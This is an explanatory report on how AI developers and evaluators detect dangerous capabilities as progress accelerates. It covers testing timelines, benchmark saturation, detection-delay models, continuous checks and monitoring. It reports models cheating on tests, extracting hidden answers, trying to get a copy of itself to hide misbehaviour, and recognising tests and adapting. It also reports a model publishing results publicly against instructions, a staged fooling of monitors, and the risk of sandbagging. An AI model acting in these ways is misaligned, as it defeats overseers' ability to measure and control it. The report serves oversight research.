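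The index is also too imprecise to show where a model is within its buffer. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. Training computation grows 5x a year, so effective computation grows about 30x a year. The index rises 14 points in that time, so a 6x buffer in effective computation is worth about 7 points. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score is almost that wide.

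More frequent measurements speed up detection only modestly, mainly because a faster trend takes time to diverge from the old one. If the company scored a new model every six weeks instead of every three months, it would detect a doubled pace in nine months instead of twelve.

A quicker check is whether new models score above the old trend line. Six months after the pace doubles, a new model should score about 7 points above the line. With a typical error of 2 points, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for uncertainty in the line. But the company couldn't yet tell whether the pace had increased or there had been a single jump. Some people interpreted Mythos as a single jump.

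A company setting a safety buffer probably shouldn't wait for statistical proof that AI progress has sped up. The usual statistical standard protects against announcing a change that hasn't happened. If the company widens its buffer because of a false alarm, it runs some unnecessary tests and adds some safeguards early, and it can reverse the decision later. If it waits and the speed-up is real, it may spend months using a model that is already over the threshold.

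### Using forecasts instead

A company could avoid the delay by forecasting the speed-up and widening its buffer in advance. But recent AI forecasts have been poor, and most of the errors have been underestimates of progress, which would leave the buffer too small to be safe.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

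Forecasts of research automation have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that models would be able to speed up companies' internal research by around 2x in early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic reached about 2x in October 2026, more than a year earlier.

Errors of this size would have mattered for a company with a 6x buffer. If it had trusted the top of Greenblatt's range, 1.3 times the old pace, it would have expected a model to grow 5.9x over a 4x interval and a month of testing, and so kept the buffer at 6x. At 1.9 times the old pace, the model grows 7.0x and passes the threshold before the results are ready.

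A company that relies on forecasts should therefore size its buffer for the fast end of the plausible range. METR's upper figure of 3x, for example, would require a buffer of 9.7x, compared with 7.2x for its central estimate of 2x. The record doesn't justify multiplying every forecast by a fixed correction, because Todd's review covers one 18-month period, and a few surprising models could have made many forecasts wrong at once. Company leaders, who know the most about unreleased models but also have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, erred slightly the other way.

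### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

AI progress can speed up because a company buys more chips, hires more people or finds an unusually good idea. The slope of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, when AI systems did little research, and the change coincided with a new training method. Anthropic's threshold is met only if automation is a plausible cause of the speed-up, so a company has to examine inputs such as chips and staff as well as its scores.

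METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, but thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety before METR could reach conclusions. This division matters because shifting computation towards capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI.

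Asking staff is the simplest way to estimate AI's contribution, but their answers may be unreliable. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also criticized the report's overall argument because it left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

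A company can also measure its output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace of progress, which she thinks would now take about ten times as much research labour. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

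In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend combining several measures because none tracks automation perfectly. Companies could record researcher headcount, how they divide their computation, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They could also run randomized trials that compare people and AI systems on research work, though these take more effort. If the rate of progress doubled while headcount and computation stayed on trend, automation would be the likely explanation.

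A company doesn't need to know what caused a speed-up before it widens its safety buffer. Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress increases other AI risks whatever its cause. The cause matters more for predicting the pace of progress over the next year. A one-off purchase of chips raises the pace for a while, but automation may keep raising it as the models improve.

### When an index stops working

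An index can also miss a speed-up if its benchmark has too few hard questions. METR's time horizon has nearly reached that point. The best measured model reached about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI partly because the time-horizon benchmark contained only a few tasks that frontier models couldn't complete. If a model improves on tasks that the benchmark doesn't include, its progress may seem to slow when it is speeding up.

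The ECI avoids this only if Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks. Earlier work found that its slope changes little with the choice of benchmarks, but future additions will need the same check. Scores also depend on the tools a model has and how much computation it can use to answer. If newer models make better use of both, a test that tightly limits them will underestimate recent progress.

Both indices contain mostly tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for companies to train their models on. For this reason, METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. Progress could double in pace on such tasks but speed up less on messy work such as planning an attack, so a company should also track the pace on its own tests for each danger.

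Revenue can't saturate in the same way, and it reflects what customers will pay for real work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized 8x in early 2026. But much of this rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, because it had been growing 10x a year while OpenAI grew 3x to 4x. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8x in the first year and 8.3x in the second, even though neither company's growth has sped up.

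## How long testing takes and how late it can detect danger

A company has to finish a round of tests before it can act on the results, even if it knows exactly how fast its models are improving. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed about a month for testing and a decision. More computation can shorten some parts of that process, but other parts depend on how fast people work.

### The stages of a round

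Most of the durations in this table come from *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a first-hand account by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests many models before release.

| Stage | Time | Can more computation shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (threat models, tasks, human comparison scores) | Months or more, mostly before the round starts | Barely |
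| Elicitation | Part of a standard test of one to two weeks | Partly |
| Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report | Yes |
| Expert red-teaming | One to two weeks if limited, several weeks in full | No |
| Trials with human participants | Several weeks | No |
| Analysis | Part of each stage above | Partly |
| Decision | Within Anthropic's month | No |

Preparing the test takes longest. For its time-horizon test, METR had to find skilled people and time them on each task. In replies to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR staff estimated that an incomplete set of these timings took several researcher-years. Running the model is much easier. According to *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, or roughly 1,800 attempts for 228 tasks. With enough chips, evaluators can run most of these at once.

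Computers do most of the elicitation, but a person usually has to study the failures and decide what to try next. Evaluators also need separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test, because a model tuned on the test questions would look stronger than it is.

In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to do something dangerous. The AI Security Institute usually runs each scenario only once because of the effort involved. Hiring more experts lets it cover more scenarios in the same time but doesn't make any one of them faster. The same is true of trials with human participants.

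Anthropic's 2025 policy also required staff to write a report on the model's capabilities after testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then had to decide whether the model was far enough from each threshold. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share the decision with the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. For high-stakes decisions, they expected to consult people inside and outside the company first, so a worrying result would probably take longer to act on than a reassuring one.

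Testing also takes longest for the most dangerous models. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, adds manual work if those tests show a relevant increase in ability, and moves to full red-teaming and possibly human trials if the results are still concerning. Going through every step in turn could easily take five weeks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers can compare a new model with its predecessor within days, but that checking whether the new model has a key ability for an attack can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are unclear. A month may therefore be enough for a typical model but too short for one close to a threshold.

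Evaluators can save time by reusing earlier conclusions. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to show that the new model was a small improvement. This saves less time as progress speeds up, because fewer new models are small improvements.

### How much time outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators rarely get a month to test a frontier model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have published.

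| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

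Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and most test methods. The testing periods in the table range from three to about 15 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and spot-checked it, and many companies don't publish testing times at all. The list is good evidence that outside testing is short, but weaker evidence that it is getting shorter. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, for example, and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. A developer's own staff can also start earlier and work for longer than outsiders do.

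In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some testers said they got days with a model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection that limited how many requests they could send to the model, so they couldn't run large tests even when the tests were ready. The computing cost of large tests was also rising. Outside evaluators may therefore be unable to speed up even the stages that more computation could shorten.

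Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. Evaluators depend on companies for access, so they "have to stay on their good side", which makes it hard to insist on another two weeks of testing. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to models and free use of them.

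Money alone wouldn't quickly fix the shortage of evaluators. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because receiving a million documents is as useless to them as receiving none.

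### When a test stops giving information

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a new model has twice the odds of getting each one right. If the old model scored 50, the new one should score about 67. Luck typically shifts a score in that range by about 5 points, so the improvement is easy to see. If the old model scored 98, the new one should score about 99, but luck typically shifts the score by 1.4 points, which is more than the improvement. Evaluators could average out the luck by running the saturated test every day, but they still wouldn't learn how either model does on harder questions.

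METR has had this problem with its time-horizon test. Of the 228 tasks, 82 take a person less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of these and 94% of the tasks that take 16 minutes to about an hour, so its success on the shortest ones added almost no information. METR could find the model's limit only by using tasks that it sometimes failed, and there were few of those.

In late January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a week later. METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon still ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos in March and put its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

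Harder tests take so long to build that models can become too capable for them before they are finished. METR worked with Epoch AI on a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and METR staff reported that models had partly saturated it during development. If time horizons grow 10x a year, they grow about 3.2x in six months, so a team that spent six months building a test around 16-hour tasks would need 50-hour tasks by the time it finished. A person needs more than a working week to complete a 50-hour task, and evaluators have to time many such attempts. METR staff expect the difficulty of building these tasks to grow exponentially, until the test is no longer worth maintaining in its original form.

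Hacking tests have the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone for a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

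A test can also lose its value because models cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

- about 11 hours if it counted them as failures
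- 71 hours if it discarded them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR considered none of these figures reliable, but still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a long-term trend is weakest as evidence when progress is speeding up, and evaluators then most need a measurement that doesn't depend on the trend.

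### How weak tests delay detection

Testing can be late even if evaluators start on time and finish quickly, because the tests may miss an ability that the model already has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. It has four main variables:

- y is the AI system's true level of danger, on a single scale.
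- y* is the threshold that evaluators want to detect.
- r is the sensitivity of the tests, which can differ at each level of danger.
- ŷ is the evaluators' estimate, the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

The tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there, so the estimate is either correct or too low. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance that evaluators have still not noticed that a system is above the threshold is

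chance of a miss = e^(−r × (y − y*))

A system one point over the threshold has a 61% chance of going unnoticed if the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5, and a 14% chance if the sensitivity is 2. For a system high on the scale, the estimate is also too low, by an average of about 1 divided by the sensitivity. That is 2 points for the weaker tests and half a point for the stronger ones.

Bova and colleagues worked through several cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. In some, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money to build harder tests. The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

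| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost none | 0.5 points |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 points |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 points |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | About 40% | 1.27 points |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it excludes crossings that evaluators never detect. If the threshold is above level 6, where the tests are very weak, the chance of missing a crossing exceeds 80%, even with strong tests at lower levels. A company with saturated tests is in much the same position, since it can measure weaker models accurately but has few tests that work near the threshold.

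Evaluators could instead spend their whole budget on tests near the threshold. But Bova and colleagues found that without good tests at lower levels, nobody sees danger rising, so a company has no warning and little reason to prepare. Spending it all on tests just above the current level of danger is also risky, because each estimate depends on earlier estimates that were already too low. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test.

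They also simulated competition between companies. Investment in new tests starts high, then falls quickly as the rewards for releasing a model grow. The estimate of danger becomes more accurate at first, because the early money paid for tests at levels that systems had not yet reached. Then the systems outgrow those tests. Just past the threshold, the estimate falls far below the true level of danger, and evaluators are unlikely ever to detect that a system has crossed it.

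The simulation assumes that competition reduces spending on tests, an idea that Bova and colleagues took from earlier models of technology races. It therefore isn't evidence that companies will cut their spending. It is more useful for showing that the effects of a cut stay hidden for a while, and that the record looks best shortly before the tests fail. Starting late also makes testing harder, because a company has to build the same tests in less time and with less data on how fast danger is rising.

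Nobody knows how sensitive any test of dangerous capabilities really is, so Bova and colleagues' model can't predict an actual delay. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions, including a single scale of danger, are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out the time needed to run a test. In reality, the delay from weak tests adds to the interval between rounds and the length of each round. Faster progress makes the delay worse by leaving less time to build tests for the next level.

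Testing rules assume that warning signs will appear in time for a scheduled test to catch them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no one can currently justify this assumption, and that regulators should require developers to publish it with their reasons for believing it.

### Whether AI can speed up testing

If AI doubles the pace of progress, a company has to halve the length of a test round to keep the same buffer. Suppose a 30-day round has 10 days of work that computation can speed up and 20 days that depend on people. Making the first part ten times as fast shortens the round to 21 days. In general,

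speed-up of the round = 1 ÷ (p + c ÷ s)

where p is the share of the round that depends on people, c is the share that computation can shorten, and s is how much faster that share becomes. With these numbers, the round becomes only 1.4 times as fast, and no amount of computation could make it more than 1.5 times as fast. To halve the round, AI would have to take over some of the work that people do.

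Automation has already taken over part of the testing work. The AI Security Institute uses language models to grade answers against marking guides written by experts, and checks their scores against those of human experts. METR has released Hawk, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a platform for running evaluations at massive scale in the cloud. METR staff are also studying whether AI can estimate how hard a task is, which would remove the need to time people on it.

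The best result so far comes from reviewing what models do during tests. In 2025 METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while solving a problem. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading, so the automated review wasn't enough by itself.

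Some of the work will be harder to automate. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices need human participants, and experts have to check the AI graders' work. If an expert spent an hour on each attempt, checking 5% of 1,800 attempts would take 90 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work.

The model being tested may be helping to produce the evidence about itself. One frontier company suggested that EquiStamp could use the company's own model to find new security flaws instead of buying them. But such a test would contain only flaws that the model can find, so it couldn't measure the model's limits. A model that deliberately underperforms could also leave out the hardest flaws it finds. Using a different developer's model would reduce this risk, though a weaker model might miss flaws that the tested model could find.

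Reviews of a model's reasoning have a similar weakness, because the model writes the text that the reviewer reads. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the second explanation plausible.

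Research by the nonprofit Transluce also suggests that models' reasoning is becoming less revealing. It found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who they think is asking, and are more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

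Automated review can work well as long as models plan in writing and the writing is honest. In one METR exercise, a researcher playing an AI model disabled or fooled a company's monitoring systems with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR warns that future models might look better behaved only because they have learned to evade monitoring. It believes ordinary pre-release tests can't check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

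## Proposals for continuous testing

A full round of tests takes weeks, so no company can run one every day. Proposals for continuous testing aim to add faster checks between full rounds or make some of those rounds unnecessary. The term covers four practices: automatic checks on a model during training, repeat tests throughout its life, monitoring how it behaves inside the company, and having outside evaluators work from the company's offices.

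### Automatic checks during training

A program can test each checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) by giving it a set of questions, grading the answers and comparing the score with the trend so far. Measuring loss takes almost no resources. Ordinary benchmarks take more, and tests of dangerous abilities take the most, especially if people have to fine-tune the copy first.

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed testing at exponentially shrinking intervals once a training run has used 10²² operations. Testing at fixed multiples of computation leaves long gaps late in a run, because a run uses computation at a fairly steady rate. A company that tests a 100-day run at every 4x increase in computation runs its last three tests on days 6, 25 and 100, so the final two are 75 days apart. If the interval shrinks to 1.5x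 near the end, the last three tests fall on days 44, 67 and 100, and the longest gap between them is 33 days.

Under this proposal, training would stop automatically if a check found a sudden jump in ability, or if early results suggested that the model would finish far ahead of the best existing ones. Hillebrandt also wanted developers to first try a better algorithm or dataset with far less computation, then pause and measure how much it helped. This would partly solve the problem of a single improvement worth 10x, because evaluators could test the small version before the full-sized model exists. But some algorithms, such as the transformer, help more at large scale. A small trial would have understated the transformer's gain by a factor of about four.

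Tests on checkpoints can also understate the finished model's abilities. Loss tends to improve early in training while useful abilities lag behind, and some abilities appear only near the end. So while a high score on a checkpoint is good evidence of danger, a low score is only weak evidence that the finished model will be safe. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous model at the same stage of training helps a little, if the two models gain abilities in roughly the same order.

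The way evaluators score a test can make an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it did. Suppose a task has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task only 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes the task 60% of the time. Giving credit for each correct step shows a steady rise from 80% to 95%, while counting only finished tasks shows a leap from 11% to 60%. Partial credit is much better for continuous checks because it gives an earlier warning.

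### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

A company can save money by testing in stages. It first runs a very cheap test on every checkpoint, chosen so that a model that fails the test is unlikely to have gained much ability. If a checkpoint passes, the company checks whether evaluators can run the thorough tests without undue risk, since those tests may give the model tools or access to other systems. It runs the thorough tests only on checkpoints that pass both stages.

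The AI Security Institute built its three tiers of testing on the same principle. It warns that its lightest tier has low accuracy and gives little confidence that the results show the most a model can do. It also considers it an open scientific question how far results from one tier can stand in for results from a higher one.

That uncertainty is the main weakness of staged testing, because the light test may replace the full round. Suppose a light test flags 80% of dangerous models, and a full round would detect 90% of them. If the company runs a full round only after a flag, it catches 72% of dangerous models instead of 90%. Running the light test every day helps if its misses are random, but not if the danger is biological and the test has no questions on laboratory work, because every run has the same gap.

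To learn how many dangerous models the light test lets through, a company needs to run the full round of tests on some of the models that passed.

Frequent testing also makes the questions less reliable. A company that draws 100 questions a day from a bank of 1,000 uses each one about 36 times a year. Researchers can fit the model to these questions without training it on them, for example by trying ten versions of the training data and keeping the one that does best on the daily check. This is worse with a test of dangerous abilities, because they may favour whichever version sets off no alarm. The company should therefore keep a separate set of questions for full rounds of testing, hidden from the people who train the model.

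Some outside groups already test checkpoints. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment in which the group compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints, looking for deception and sabotage. These tests show how a model changed before release, but someone still has to arrange each one separately.

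### False alarms

A daily test has many more chances to be wrong than one run twice a year. Suppose a test has a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags a safe model as dangerous one time in a hundred. Running it twice a year produces 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 false alarms a year, or one every 50 years. Running it daily produces 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 a year, or about one every 100 days.

| Schedule | False alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
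|---|---|---|
| Two rounds a year | 0.02 | 2% |
| One daily check | 3.7 | 97% |
| Ten daily checks, each for a different danger | 37 | Almost certain |
| One daily check, with each alarm confirmed by a second check | 0.04 | 4% |

The last column assumes that each day's errors are independent. In practice, a badly worded question may cause false alarms several days in a row, but the average number per year would be the same.

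Most alarms would then be false. If a model really crosses the alert threshold once every two years, a daily check produces about seven false alarms for every real one. After clearing several false alarms, staff may not look closely at the next alarm. Under Hillebrandt's automatic stop, each false alarm would also halt an expensive training run.

The obvious remedy is to raise the alert threshold until daily checks produce as few false alarms as two rounds of testing a year. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0055% for each check. If scores have a typical error of 2 points, the threshold must rise by about 3 points. On an index like Epoch AI's, where a 6x buffer is worth about 7 points, the company would lose more than two fifths of its warning.

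A better approach is to keep the alert threshold low and make the first response small. When an alarm sounds, the company repeats the check with new questions, and begins a full round of testing or pauses training only if the second check also raises an alarm. If the two checks have independent errors, a false alarm passes both once every 27 years, and confirming a real one takes an extra day or so. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though, since both checks may share the same weak grader or the same poor choice of tasks. Hillebrandt would handle the problem statistically, by setting the overall error rate in advance and adjusting each test for the number of others.

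### Tests across a model's whole life

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its developer never trains it again. The AI Security Institute has suggested a more sophisticated approach that would test a system whenever there is reason to expect a meaningful increase in risk. It gives three kinds of occasion:

- The model beats the previous best systems on general benchmarks, during training or after deployment.
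- The developer changes the system significantly, for instance by adding web search, letting it read longer documents or allowing customers to fine-tune it.
- Someone outside the company finds a way to get more out of existing models, such as better software for running agents or a new way around safeguards.

Few developers' triggers would catch the last of these, because nothing about the model or its release has changed. Yet it accounts for much of E, the gain from later enhancements in the buffer rule. A company that retests its released models when a new technique appears can measure that gain instead of guessing it. The results would also help with the next model by showing how much ability a year of outside tinkering typically adds.

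The number of tests depends on events, so the workload is hard to plan. Even the Institute's light tier takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If a model has three major updates, gains two new tools and is affected by one outside discovery in a year, it needs six of these tests, or six to twelve weeks of work. A company with five such models would need 30 to 60 weeks of work a year, not counting deep tests. It would have to automate most of this work or bundle several small changes into one test.

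Retesting is most useful while the developer can still act on the result. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can restrict it the same day a retest shows it has become dangerous. If anyone can download the model, or a thief has copied it, the developer can't withdraw those copies, but the result still gives other people time to prepare.

An assessment can also cover a company's AI activity instead of following one model through its life. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, so the pilot covered strong unreleased models that a test tied to a launch would reach too late.

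### Monitoring models in internal use

Tests place a model in situations that evaluators have thought of, while monitoring examines what it does in real work. A case from 2026 shows how much tests can miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős.

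OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something the company would never have approved. Tests built around shorter tasks gave it little opportunity to do either.

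OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that when the model did better on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Training the model to remember its instructions through long sessions also helped. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at what happened. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and kept adjusting the deliberately cautious monitor to reduce needless interruptions.

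The case is strong evidence that tests before deployment are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work, because OpenAI gave no detection rate, judged the severity itself, and acknowledged that replaying a session does not always reproduce the behaviour. The case also shows the limits of catching misconduct as it happens, since OpenAI quickly withdrew the results from the public site but others had already seen the method and built on it.

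In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI described a much broader system. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
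2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available, using more computation as the concern grows.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

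The last rule is a sensible way to handle false alarms because work stops if staff are unsure, so a busy team can't leave an ambiguous alert unresolved while the model continues. The detectors can be sensitive because the investigators filter their output before anyone is paged. Even so, if both steps take their full 30 minutes, a model has an hour to act after a problem is first detected.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models, so the total depends on how much is monitored. If a company uses 1,000 units of computation to run models and monitors 400 of those units, monitoring takes about 80 units, or 8% of the 1,000. Monitoring everything would take 200. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI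 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share of its computation the system covers, so outsiders can't work out how much computation monitoring takes in total or how much activity goes unmonitored.

Anthropic plans wider monitoring, which its policy calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published constitution for its models. Covering people as well as models makes sense, since an employee could also tamper with a training run. The plan is part of Anthropic's response to models that could automate research, and the company promises to report on the plan's status in its Risk Reports.

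Monitoring cannot reveal an ability that a model has no occasion to use. A company whose staff use a model only to write software could monitor it for a year and learn nothing about its skill in virology. Monitoring would also miss a model's ability to sabotage a training run if the model never tried. It is therefore suited to dangers that depend on how a model behaves, but a company learns little from it about what a thief or a determined customer could make the model do. Monitoring has an advantage over tests because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being evaluated. That advantage may shrink if models learn that the company also monitors their work.

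### Evaluators based inside companies

Outside evaluators need to see more than a finished model to check how good a company's tests and monitors are. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment, and a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

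Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to do this with a team from METR. Six METR employees work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, although it can require some redactions.

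According to Bot Mutiny, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its study of research acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks on a single question. Under the publication rules, Anthropic made redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers, but METR was free to say that material had been redacted, state its main conclusions about risk, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they must take on trust, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have hidden.

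OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table is based on the terms the groups published and those quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
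| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Its own software for analysing models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

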